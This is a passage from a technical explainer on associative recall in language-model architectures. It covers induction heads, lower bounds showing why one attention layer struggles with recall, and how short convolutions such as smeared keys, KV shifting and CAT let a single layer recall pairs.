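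A less obvious bias arises because a token counts as an AR hit only if the earlier pair actually repeats. When a text contains "Tim Rice" and later "Tim Cook", a model that predicts "Rice" the second time has its error counted among the other tokens. The AR slice therefore captures the benefit of correct copying but leaves out the errors from wrong copying. A model that copies too readily would do very well on AR hits and slightly worse elsewhere, which may partly explain attention's pattern of results. This effect would inflate the share of the gap due to recall, though the published figures don't allow an estimate of how much.

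The share of the gap attributed to recall also depends on the frequency limit. The limit of 1,250 occurrences in 10 billion training tokens, or one in eight million, is arbitrary, and the gap grows as pairs become rarer. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena and RWKV trailed attention by about 1.8 perplexity points on AR hits, but by 12.0 and 13.2 on pairs that occurred only once in training. A model is unlikely to have memorized a pair it saw once, so this is good evidence that the difference concerns the use of context. Larger models can memorize more pairs, so a fixed limit measures something slightly different at each model size.

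Repeated pairs were more common in scientific papers, computer code and technical question-and-answer pages than in books, Wikipedia and general web pages. Papers repeat terms and citations, and programs repeat the names of functions and variables. Weak recall would therefore hurt a model meant for programming more than the average over the Pile suggests.

### Newer recurrent models

H3, Hyena and the 2023 version of RWKV are no longer the strongest alternatives to attention. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis on newer recurrent models. It also introduces the Bayesian Layer, a recurrent layer that tracks how certain each part of its memory is and uses this to set how strongly new information overwrites that part.

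They trained small models, with 14 to 17 million parameters excluding embeddings, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model processed 520 million tokens, and the results are averages over three training runs. Under their stricter rule for AR hits, a pair could occur at most 16 times in the training text, and its last appearance had to be in the same article and within 1,024 tokens. Of the 325,473 test tokens, 4,301 (1.3%) qualified.

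| Model | Overall perplexity | Perplexity on AR hits | Accuracy, pair 1–64 tokens back | Accuracy, pair 257–1,024 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19.35 | 3.92 | 83% | 61% |
| RWKV-7 | 17.49 | 7.31 | 74% | 39% |
| Bayesian Layer (in RWKV-7) | 18.12 | 6.37 | 76% | 42% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 17.85 | 8.20 | 74% | 37% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.58 | 9.29 | 71% | 36% |
| Mamba-2 | 18.61 | 20.02 | 59% | 21% |
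| MesaNet | 20.69 | 12.78 | 65% | 29% |

Attention was still clearly the best at recall, and its lead grew with distance. It was 9 percentage points more accurate than RWKV-7 when the earlier pair was close, and over 21 points more accurate when the pair was at least 257 tokens back. But in overall perplexity, attention beat only MesaNet. The formula for the share of the gap due to recall gives about 23% for MesaNet. Attention had no perplexity advantage over the other models, and the formula would give a negative number for them.

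Since so few tokens were AR hits, even large differences in recall barely affected overall perplexity. If RWKV-7 had matched attention on AR hits, its overall perplexity would have fallen only from 17.49 to about 17.35. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet had almost the same overall perplexity, but Mamba-2's perplexity on AR hits was more than twice Gated DeltaNet's.

These results do not refute the earlier ones, because the models were much smaller, the stricter rule left fewer AR hits, and the training went through a small corpus several times. These conditions may favour recurrent models, and attention models might again do better with more data. But the results do show that the 82% figure depends on the architectures and how they were trained. Newer recurrent models can make up for weak recall by predicting other tokens better, so ranking models by recall can give a different order from ranking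 them by overall perplexity.

Changing a model can also improve its recall while making its perplexity worse. Dowling and colleagues replaced four of the 24 sequence mixers in a trained Gated DeltaNet with Bayesian Layers. The modified model averaged 25.5% accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack tests of 8,192 tokens, compared with 20.5% for the original design after further training, but its perplexity on ordinary text was 3% to 4% higher.

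### Recall and in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for several abilities. Often they mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Sometimes they mean, more broadly, that a model predicts later parts of a text better because it has more context. In one appendix, Arora and colleagues use the term for perplexity on rare repeated pairs, which by definition makes in-context learning the same as recall.

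The main evidence for a link comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses the general meaning of in-context learning and scores each model by its average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th. For models of very different sizes, the score settled at about −0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about one and a half times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. The score improved suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Models with only one layer showed no such change.

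To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from small trained models. Removing induction heads worsened the score most, and in small models without feed-forward networks these heads accounted for nearly all of the score. They did not run this test on their large models. They rated their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without feed-forward networks, medium and causal for small models with them, and medium and only correlational for large models.

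Even the strong evidence concerns a type of attention head that can do more than exact recall. In a larger model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that completed exact repetitions and also matched sentences with their translations. A test of exact recall would not detect the second ability, but removing such a head would eliminate both.

Later experiments removed heads from larger models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing a small fraction of the induction heads in Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and InternLM2 (20 billion) reduced accuracy on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task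 that the examples demonstrate. Across 12 models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so recall may be a step towards few-shot learning even where other mechanisms later matter more.

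## How attention recalls a pair, and why one layer falls short

Transformers usually do associative recall with induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning. An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer to prepare the sequence for it, which is why depth matters so much for such a simple task.

### The two-layer circuit

In the sequence A 4 B 3 B, the answer is 3. An attention head at the last B can easily find the earlier B, but the answer is the token after it. The two-layer circuit solves this by moving information about every token one place to the right before the search.

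The first layer contains a previous-token head. At each position, it puts nearly all its attention on the previous position and copies the identity of the token there. Since attention only adds to a token's vector, the head can write the copy into coordinates that the token's own identity does not use. After the first layer, the vector at 3 separately records that the current token is 3 and that the previous token was B.

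The second layer contains the induction head. It computes its query vector from the current token's identity and its key vectors from the coordinates that hold the previous token.

| Position | Token | Preceded by | Match with the last B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | nothing | no |
| 1 | 4 | A | no |
| 2 | B | 4 | no |
| 3 | 3 | B | yes |
| 4 | B | 3 | no |

Only position 3 matches. The value vector there encodes its token, 3, so the head copies 3 to the last position and the model outputs it.

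Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a small trained model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads used its output in their key vectors. To check that the heads did not depend on ordinary word statistics, the researchers gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places. When a token had not appeared before, they attended to a special marker at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing.

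In longer texts, the matching position must outscore the others by more. If it has a score of 10 and all others have 0, it gets 98.9% of the weight against 255 other candidates, but only 18% against 100,000. To get 99% of the weight against 100,000, it needs a score of about 16. The required score grows with the logarithm of the length, so it stays manageable.

### What the first step needs to know about position

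The previous-token head ignores what the tokens are and needs only to tell which position comes immediately before the current one. With rotary encoding this is straightforward, since the attention scores already depend on distance. With sine and cosine waves it takes one more step. Let a wave of frequency $\omega$ represent position $i$ as $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. Moving forward one position is then a rotation by the angle $\omega$, and a learned matrix can build this rotation into the comparison, so that the score of position $j$ becomes

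$$p_i \cdot R\,p_j = \cos\big(\omega(i-j-1)\big).$$

This is largest at $j = i-1$. A single wave peaks again one period further back, but adding waves of several frequencies leaves one clear maximum. Softmax still puts some weight on the other positions. The exact method that Yang and colleagues list for fetching the previous token works only with hard attention, an idealized version that gives all the weight to the highest score.

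Models that add position vectors to their token vectors have a second way to do recall. In the first layer, a head at the last B finds the earlier B by its content and copies its position, 2. This head must avoid matching the last B with itself. In the second layer, another head uses the copied position to attend to position 3. This method changes the query instead of the keys, but it also takes two steps, and the second needs the result of the first.

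### How training builds the circuit

Training will not necessarily find a circuit just because one exists. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how this circuit forms. They trained a two-layer Transformer with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32 symbols to give the value for a queried key, then worked out the algorithm from its weights. Each weight matrix had one dominant pattern. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second compared the current token with what the first had retrieved, and the output layer passed on the second layer's result.

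To analyse the process mathematically, Muşat and colleagues simplified the network. Keys and values became random vectors of $D$ numbers, and each layer appended its output to the existing vector instead of adding it. The simplified network has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 when $D$ is 64. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, however large $D$ is. In their experiments only three of the 19 parameters grew large:

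- the strength with which each value attends to the key before it
- the strength with which the query attends to values whose retrieved key matches it
- the strength with which the output layer passes on the retrieved value

When they fixed the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

The three parts form in the reverse of the order in which the network uses them. The output connection forms first, because untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the right value, and passing that on is slightly better than outputting nothing. The second-layer match forms next, and it can start before any previous-token head exists. An untrained first layer averages over all visible tokens, so a key makes up a larger share of the average at the value right after it than at any later value. The first key, for example, makes up half of the average at its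 own value and a quarter at the next one. This difference is a weaker version of the signal that the previous-token head will later write, but the second layer can begin to use it. Once it does, a sharper signal would lower the loss a great deal, so the previous-token head forms last.

With $N$ pairs in the context, the output connection forms in time proportional to $N$, and the other two form in time proportional to $N^2$. Going from 16 pairs to 64 would therefore make the circuit take about 16 times as long to form. The proof relies on further assumptions, including that all the vectors are at right angles and that the query always refers to the last pair, so the exact rate may differ in ordinary training. The order in which the parts form is probably the more useful finding. Each part helps somewhat before the next exists, so training can build the circuit gradually.

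### What one layer cannot combine

In the first layer, the key vector at 3 represents only "a 3 at position 3", not the B before it. A head at the last B can attend to the earlier B, but the value vector there contains nothing about the 3 that follows. Adding heads to the same layer does not solve this, because heads in a layer run in parallel and none receives another's output.

According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models without feed-forward networks instead learn to combine statistics about which token follows which with skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Most of the heads in such a model are devoted to copying, but they copy any earlier token that could plausibly come next. Even the skip-trigrams are crude, because where a head attends and what it copies are determined separately. A head that uses an earlier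 "keep" to make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

Four sequences make the obstacle exact:

| Sequence | Answer |
|---|---|
| A 4 B 3 B | 3 |
| B 4 A 3 B | 4 |
| A 3 B 4 B | 4 |
| B 3 A 4 B | 3 |

Suppose the layer has one head and no feed-forward network. Let $g$ be the amount by which the head's output favours the answer 3 over the answer 4. From the formula for attention,

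$$g = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}u_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and $u_j$ is how far its value vector favours 3. The denominator is positive, so the numerator alone determines the sign. All four sequences end in the same B, which means that each term in the numerator depends on one token and its position and on nothing else.

Now compare the first and last sequences with the middle two. Taken together, each pair of sequences has one A and one B at position 0, one 4 and one 3 at position 1, and so on. The numerators of the first and last sequences must therefore add up to the same total as those of the middle two. But correct answers require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative. No setting of the weights can achieve this, at any width. (The vector of the last B also contributes directly to the output, but this adds the same constant to $g$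 each time, and the argument still goes through.)

Adding a feed-forward network after the attention, or using more heads, removes this contradiction. The remaining problem is how much information the layer must bring to the last position.

### The INDEX argument

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) quantify that amount in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They use the version of the task in which a key can appear more than once and its latest occurrence counts. Their proof turns a one-layer Transformer into a solution to a problem about sending messages.

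In this problem, called INDEX, Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing $i^*$, and Bob must then state bit $i^*$ of her string. Her message needs at least $k$ bits, which is enough to send the whole string. With fewer than $k$ bits, there are fewer messages than strings, so two different strings must share a message. If $i^*$ is a position where those strings differ, Bob will give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them.

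Alice and Bob can encode their problem as a recall sequence. Alice's bits $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the values, and Bob supplies the keys $e_1,\dots,e_k$. He sets key number $i^*$ to "?" and all the others to 0. The sequence is

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \dots e_k\, f_k\, ?$$

with a length of $n = 2k+1$. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2, they get 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The token after the earlier "?" is 0, which is Alice's second bit. Any model that does recall correctly on such sequences will output the bit that Bob needs.

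Suppose a one-layer Transformer can do this. Its attention output at the last position is a ratio of two sums, and both sums split into a part from the values and a part from the keys and the final query:

$$\text{output} = \frac{N_{\text{val}} + N_{\text{key}}}{Z_{\text{val}} + Z_{\text{key}}}, \qquad N_{\text{val}} = \sum_{j \in \text{values}} e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad Z_{\text{val}} = \sum_{j \in \text{values}} e^{s_j}.$$

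$N_{\text{key}}$ and $Z_{\text{key}}$ are the same sums over the other tokens. Alice and Bob both know the final "?", so both can compute the query vector. Apart from that vector, each term in $N_{\text{val}}$ and $Z_{\text{val}}$ depends only on one of Alice's tokens and its position, so she can compute these two sums without knowing Bob's number. Likewise, Bob can compute $N_{\text{key}}$ and $Z_{\text{key}}$ without knowing Alice's bits.

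For each head, Alice sends $r = N_{\text{val}}/Z_{\text{val}}$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $t = \ln Z_{\text{val}}$, a single number. Bob then recovers the head's output as

$$\frac{r e^{t} + N_{\text{key}}}{e^{t} + Z_{\text{key}}}.$$

He repeats this for every head, runs the rest of the network himself and reads off the answer. If the network computes with $p$ bits of precision, Sanford and colleagues show that it is enough for Alice to round her numbers to $3p$ binary places. Including the digits before the point, that comes to roughly $4p$ bits per number, or about $4hdp$ bits for $h$ heads. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work,

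$$4hdp \gtrsim k = \frac{n-1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad hdp \gtrsim \frac{n-1}{8}.$$

The number of heads times the width times the precision must therefore grow in proportion to sequence length. A bigger feed-forward network does not help, because the proof holds for any key, value and query vectors computed from a token and its position, and for any function applied to the attention output.

Two layers need far less. Sanford and colleagues cite two-layer constructions that keep the number of heads and the width constant, with only the precision growing in proportion to $\log n$, as long as the vocabulary has at most $n$ symbols. Some growth is expected, because naming one of $n$ positions takes $\log_2 n$ bits. For a sequence of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, while the one-layer bound on $hdp$ is about 125,000.

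The proof requires Alice to compute her half of the sum alone. If the key vector at a value's position also included information about the preceding token, she would need Bob's keys to compute it, and the proof would fail. A short convolution adds that information to the key vector.

### What the bound allows

The bound rules out only small one-layer models, and for short sequences it rules out only very small ones. A large enough layer can gather the whole list of pairs at the last position, where its feed-forward network can do the lookup.

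For example, take 16 pairs in the first 32 positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. Give the layer 32 heads. Each attends, by position alone, to one of the 32 places and copies the token there into its own set of coordinates. Any later token then has the full list in its vector. Let each symbol's embedding contain its number, from 0 to 8,191, and the 13 binary digits of that number. The feed-forward network can test for a match with the function

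$$\text{hat}(z) = \max(0, z+1) - 2\max(0, z) + \max(0, z-1),$$

which is 1 when $z = 0$ and 0 at every other whole number. Let $k$ be the number of a stored key, $q$ that of the current token, and $b$ one binary digit of the stored value. Then

$$\text{hat}\big(k - q + 10{,}000\,(1-b)\big)$$

is 1 if the key matches and the digit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding the results over the 16 pairs gives that digit of the answer. This takes three hidden units for each digit of each pair, or $16 \times 13 \times 3 = 624$ in total, and the whole construction fits within a width of 512.

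This is an impractical way to do recall, because the layer needs two more heads for every extra pair, the kind of growth the theorem requires, and the heads are tied to fixed positions. But it shows that a single layer of ordinary attention can represent recall of 16 pairs at a size that researchers routinely train.

The theorem as stated also assumes that the model is right on every sequence. Allowing some errors changes little. By a standard extension of the INDEX argument, being right 90% of the time on random bits still requires a message of about $0.53k$ bits.

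### Wide one-layer models still fail

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, trained one-layer attention models on MQAR with 8,192 symbols. The models had widths from 64 to 2,048, and each layer included a feed-forward network. There were four settings: 64 tokens with 4 pairs, 128 with 8, 256 with 16, and 512 with 64. In each setting, the models trained for 50 passes over 100,000 sequences. The reported accuracy is for the best learning rate, over three random seeds.

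One-layer attention failed in every setting, and making it wider did not help. Even the narrowest two-layer model solved the hardest setting. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that one layer has too little memory, citing Sanford and colleagues, and that it lacks the expressive power to complete an induction head.

The first explanation does not fit the models' sizes. In the setting with 256 tokens, the 16 values hold $16 \times 13 = 208$ bits, so by the INDEX argument $hdp$ must be at least about 52. A standard Transformer divides its width among its heads, so $hd$, the number of heads times the width per head, is the width of the model. At 32-bit precision, $hdp$ is $2{,}048 \times 32 = 65{,}536$ for the widest model, over a thousand times the bound, and 2,048 for the narrowest, about 40 times the bound. Even if only one bit of each number were usable, $hdp$ for the widest model would still be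 about 39 times the bound.

The results also don't fit a shortage of memory. Attention's accuracy stayed flat as the width grew 32-fold. If memory had been the limit, accuracy should have risen, as it did for the recurrent models in the same experiments.

Okpekpe and Orvieto report that one-layer attention recalled one pair on average in every setting, and they take this as a sign of limited memory. But a model that ignored the query and picked at random from the $N$ values in the context would also get one of $N$ pairs right on average. The accuracy suggests that the models were doing this, which is the skip-trigram behaviour Elhage and colleagues described, in which a model copies something plausible from the context regardless of which key it belongs to.

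Guessing of this kind might also explain why the one-layer attention model's loss changed suddenly partway through training while its accuracy hardly moved. Okpekpe and Orvieto interpret this as an attempt to form induction heads that one layer cannot complete. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to restrict its guesses to values in the context. With 16 pairs, this would cut the loss from $\ln 8192 = 9.0$ to $\ln 16 = 2.8$ but raise accuracy only to about 6%.

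The theorem therefore does not explain why these models failed, so we also have to consider whether training can find a solution. The one-layer construction has 32 heads that must each learn to attend to a different position, and a feed-forward network that must compare symbols by number. Attending to the right position helps little until the feed-forward network can use the head's output, and the network can't learn to use that output until the heads have learned their positions. The two-layer circuit, by contrast, improves the loss at each stage of learning. Gradient descent probably finds solutions like the two-layer circuit and misses those like the one-layer construction, although no one has proved this for one-layer attention on MQAR.

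Okpekpe and Orvieto's models might also have had too few heads to represent the task, a limit unrelated to total memory. The number of heads is not reported, and the construction above would not be available with only one or two. Training a one-layer model with 32 or more heads from the constructed weights, and again from random ones, would help identify the cause. If the first run kept its accuracy and the second failed, the cause would be learnability.

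One layer of ordinary attention does not learn MQAR under standard training, even at widths that give it ample memory. Real language models have many layers, so this result does not settle whether Transformers in general are limited in this way.

### Several hops

Some tasks chain several recalls, or hops. In the sequence b c a b a, the final "a" also appears earlier, followed by "b", so the first hop gives "b". That "b" also appears at the start of the sequence, followed by "c", so the second hop gives "c".

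Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that a single attention layer with $k$ heads and no feed-forward network cannot do recall with $k+1$ hops. Unlike the bound from INDEX, this one holds at any width and precision.

The proof generalizes the argument from the four sequences above. Rajaraman and colleagues start with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The output of $k$ heads is a sum of $k$ fractions. Multiplying by all the denominators, which are positive, turns it into a sum of products without changing its sign. Each product has $k$ factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product leaves out at least one of $k+1$ bits. Rajaraman and colleagues then add up the results for all strings, counting those with an even number of ones as positive and those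 with an odd number as negative. Flipping a bit that a product leaves out doesn't change the product's value, but it reverses the sign with which the product is counted, so the total is zero. A network that computed parity correctly would give a total above zero. Therefore $k$ heads cannot compute the parity of $k+1$ bits. To extend this to recall, they encode the bits in a sequence where each token depends on at most one of them and following $k+1$ hops leads to their parity.

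For a single hop, their theorem requires only one head, so it adds nothing about ordinary recall. The four sequences show that one hop needs at least two heads when no feed-forward network follows, because they encode two bits, the order of the keys and the order of the values.

The absence of a feed-forward network is an important restriction, because such a network could combine information from different positions after the attention. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that $2^n$ heads in one layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. A claim that one layer cannot do something on sequences of a fixed length is therefore incomplete without a limit on the number of heads. For multi-hop recall, the number of heads in the known one-layer solutions grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the lower bound grows only linearly, so the true requirement could be anywhere between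 the two.

### Ways around the limit

These arguments all assume that the key and its value are in different tokens, that a token's position does not reveal which key it goes with, and that heads in a layer run in parallel. Changing any one of these can make recall easy for one small layer.

If a single token stood for the whole pair "B 3", its key vector could represent B and its value vector 3, so one head could match the key and copy the value. Ordinary text sometimes comes close to this. Elhage and colleagues found that a tokenizer may encode "Ralph" as one token after a space but as "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. In their one-layer models, some heads at "R" attended back to the complete name and predicted "alph". One step was enough because the earlier token contained both the cue and the answer.

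A fixed order of keys has a similar effect. If A always comes first and B second, the value at position 3 always belongs to B, so a head at the last B can attend to position 3 without needing the earlier B. MQAR therefore has to vary the keys from one sequence to the next. Rajaraman and colleagues mention a related result by Strobl, Angluin and Frank, who showed that small one-layer Transformers can evaluate a function when its table appears in the context. By the INDEX argument, a small layer can do this only if the table's layout lets it connect an input to its output without comparing separate tokens.

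Finally, a designer could run the heads of one layer in sequence, so that the second head reads the first head's output. The first could then act as a previous-token head and the second as an induction head. Such a layer would contain the same two dependent steps as two ordinary layers, and it could no longer compute all its heads at once. Recall by matching requires information about each key to reach the next position before the search takes place, and the number of layers is only a proxy for that requirement.

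## One attention layer with a short convolution

A short convolution can replace the previous-token head by adding information about the previous token to the key vector at each position. A head can then match the cue and attend directly to the answer in a single layer. Researchers have built this into attention in several ways, each adding only a few parameters per head.

### Smeared keys

The idea appeared in 2022 as a way to test an explanation. The researchers who linked induction heads to in-context learning had seen that one-layer models never showed the sudden improvement that deeper models did. If the reason was that one layer can't form induction heads, then a change that let one layer form them should produce the improvement. Their "smeared key" mixes each token's key vector with the previous token's:

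$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns one number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ maps to the range from 0 to 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. When it is 0, each key vector represents only the previous token, which is what an induction head needs. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key vector.

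The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer models with 12 heads per layer on about 10 billion tokens of text, alongside controls that differed only in having ordinary keys. The one-layer model with smeared keys showed the sudden improvement, and its control did not. With two layers, smeared keys made the improvement come earlier. Smearing the keys adds only 12 parameters to a one-layer model, so extra size can't explain the result. However, the researchers trained each model only once. The in-context learning score measures only how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, so the result doesn't show that one layer with smeared keys predicts text as well as a deeper model.

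### KV shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, apply the same kind of mixing to the value vectors as well:

$$\hat k_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat v_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns these four numbers. For recall, the ideal setting is $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, so that each position uses the previous token as its key vector and its own token as its value vector. With the opposite setting, the head finds a matching token and returns the one before it.

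To state what one such layer can do, Xu and colleagues define an ideal induction head. With positions numbered from 1 to $L$, its output is

$$\text{IH}(x) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} w_s\,x_s, \qquad w = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_L \cdot x_{s-1}}{\tau} - m\,|L-s|\right).$$

The first term in the softmax compares the last token with the token before each position $s$, and a small $\tau$ makes the comparison sharp. The second term is a small penalty for distance, which gives the most recent of several equal matches the most weight. With $m = 0.1$, a match 20 tokens nearer than another gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight.

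Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with one shifted head computes this function exactly at width $d$, the length of the token vectors. (The formula leaves out the first and last positions, so the layer must ignore them too.) For comparison, they adapt an earlier result in which two layers of ordinary attention approximate the function at width $2d$. The two-layer construction needs twice the width because the second layer has to keep each token and its predecessor separate. The result is approximate because the previous-token head always puts a little weight on other positions, whereas a shift copies exactly.

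The one-layer result shows that a single small layer with a shift is enough. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, both results are constructions, so they don't prove that ordinary attention needs the extra width.

The shift also makes the solution easier to find in training than it is for an ordinary two-layer model, which has to learn its previous-token head from scratch. Xu and colleagues start $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ at random values between 0 and 1, with $\alpha_2 = 1 - \alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = 1 - \beta_1$. In a layer with 16 heads, one head on average starts with $\alpha_1$ below 0.25 and $\beta_1$ above 0.75, already close to the ideal setting.

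Xu and colleagues' small experiments fit this account. They trained models with about 20 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Whenever a token recurred, the token after it recurred too. One layer of ordinary attention had great difficulty learning this pattern. Two ordinary layers and one shifted layer both learned it perfectly, and the shifted layer learned much faster with half the parameters. Using four ordinary layers instead of two did not speed up learning. When the width was cut from 1,024 to 8, the two-layer ordinary model learned very poorly.

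In another experiment, the models had to memorize about 200 fixed three-token sequences and supply the third token after seeing the first two. The shift made no difference, as one would expect if it helps a model look things up in the context but doesn't help it recall facts stored in its weights.

A model can still learn the wrong rule from its training data. In A B A, the right answer is B, which is also the token just before the query. A model trained only on such short sequences could learn to repeat the previous token, and would then give C instead of B after A B C A.

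### The Convolution-Augmented Transformer

Smeared keys and KV shifting are special cases of a more general layer, the Convolution-Augmented Transformer (CAT), which Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025. It applies a learned filter to the inputs of the key, query and value vectors:

$$K = (X * F_k)W_k, \qquad Q = (X * F_q)W_q, \qquad V = (X * F_v)W_v.$$

Here $X$ is the table of token vectors, the star stands for convolution, and attention then proceeds as usual. In the simple version, each filter uses the same weights for every coordinate of the vectors, so the convolution and matrix multiplication can be done in either order. KV shifting is therefore a CAT with $F_k = [\alpha_1\;\;\alpha_2]$, $F_v = [\beta_1\;\;\beta_2]$ and no filter on the queries. A second version of CAT also lets the convolution mix information between heads.

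Three filters of width 3 add only nine numbers to a head, while the three matrices of a head of width 128 contain 49,152.

The theorems about CAT concern one attention layer with one head, no feed-forward network and no positional encoding. All token embeddings have length 1. The query and key matrices are both $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the identity, so an attention score is $\lambda$ times the dot product of two token vectors, and the head gives the most weight to the closest match. The layer's answer is the token whose embedding is nearest to the output vector.

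### Delaying the keys

Under these conditions, ordinary recall needs the delay filter $[0\;\;1]$ on the keys and no filter on the queries or values. Take the sequence a 2 c 1 a, for which the answer is 2. Suppose the embeddings are orthogonal and $\lambda = 5$.

| Position | Token | Key vector represents | Score against the last "a" | Weight | Value vector represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | nothing | 0 | 0.7% | a |
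| 1 | 2 | a | 5 | 97.4% | 2 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 0 | 0.7% | c |
| 3 | 1 | c | 0 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 4 | a | 1 | 0 | 0.7% | a |

The output is 0.974 times the embedding of 2, plus small amounts of the embeddings of a, c and 1. It is closest to the embedding of 2, so the answer is correct. The last "a" does not match itself, because its key vector represents the 1 before it.

### Delaying the values

Li and colleagues give a second solution, which leaves the keys alone and shifts the values in the other direction, so that the value vector at each position represents the next token. In a 2 c 1 a, the last "a" now matches both itself and the first "a", and each gets about half of the weight. The value vector at the first "a" represents 2, and the one at the last "a" is zero because no token follows it. The output is therefore about half the vector for 2, and doubling all the value vectors corrects this.

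This works for a complete sequence with one query at the end, but in ordinary next-token training it would leak the answer. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and those next tokens are already in the input. At "c" in the example, the correct next token is 1. No earlier "c" exists, so the head attends to "c" itself, where the value vector represents 1. The model would copy the answer instead of predicting it from earlier tokens, and it would fail when generating text, because the next token would not exist yet.

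The causal mask hides later positions, but not information about them that a filter has already moved to the current position. For this reason, Xu and colleagues shift only from earlier tokens. If the filter looks exactly one token ahead, a mask that also stopped each token from attending to itself would prevent the leak, because every other visible position would contain only tokens the model had already read. The key delay doesn't require this change to the mask.

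### Why almost any filter can recognize longer cues

Li and colleagues prove that, with almost any filter of length $N$, a single CAT layer can also do N-gram recall, where the cue is the last $N$ tokens. The filter turns each run of $N$ tokens into a weighted sum of their embeddings. They call this sum, rescaled to unit length, the run's signature. Recall then works as before, with signatures in place of single tokens. The queries use the filter, and the keys use the same filter delayed by one step, so the key filter needs a width of $N+1$.

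For this to work, different runs must have different signatures. With $N = 2$ and a filter $[F_0\;\;F_1]$, the signatures of "a b" and "b a" point in the directions

$$F_0\,b + F_1\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_0\,a + F_1\,b.$$

The filter $[1\;\;1]$ fails because it adds the two tokens without regard to order. The filter $[1\;\;0]$ gives different outputs for these two runs, but it drops the first token, so it gives the same output for "a b" and "c b". Most other filters avoid both problems.

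The general proof uses a test for whether two vectors lie along the same line. If $s_A$ and $s_Z$ are the sums for two runs before rescaling, they lie along the same line only if

$$g(F) = (s_A \cdot s_Z)^2 - \lVert s_A\rVert^2\,\lVert s_Z\rVert^2 = 0.$$

For "a b" and "b a" with orthogonal embeddings, $g(F) = -(F_0^2 - F_1^2)^2$, which is zero only if $F_0 = F_1$ or $F_0 = -F_1$. Those filters form two lines in the plane of all possible filters, and a filter chosen at random lies on neither line with probability 1.

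For longer runs, $g$ is a polynomial of degree four in the filter weights. Two different runs differ in at least one place, and the fourth power of the weight for that place has a nonzero coefficient as long as the two tokens' embeddings there don't point in the same or opposite directions. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of runs, so the bad filters for all pairs together also have no volume.

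Almost any filter works in principle, but the proof doesn't show that the signatures differ by much, and a trained model needs them to be well separated. With the filter $[1\;\;0.5]$, the signatures of "a b" and "b a" have a dot product of 0.8, so the right match scores only $0.2\lambda$ higher than the wrong one. The scale $\lambda$ must therefore be at least five times as large as for single tokens whose vectors are at right angles. With $[1\;\;0.9]$, the dot product is 0.994 and $\lambda$ must be about 180 times as large. A vocabulary of 8,000 symbols also has 64 million possible two-token runs, whose signatures must all fit into a space of perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions.

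### How sharp the attention has to be

As in the two-layer circuit, longer texts need higher scores. In the key-delay layer, with single tokens at right angles, the right position has a score of $\lambda$ and the other $L-1$ positions have a score of 0, so the right position's weight is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + L - 1}.$$

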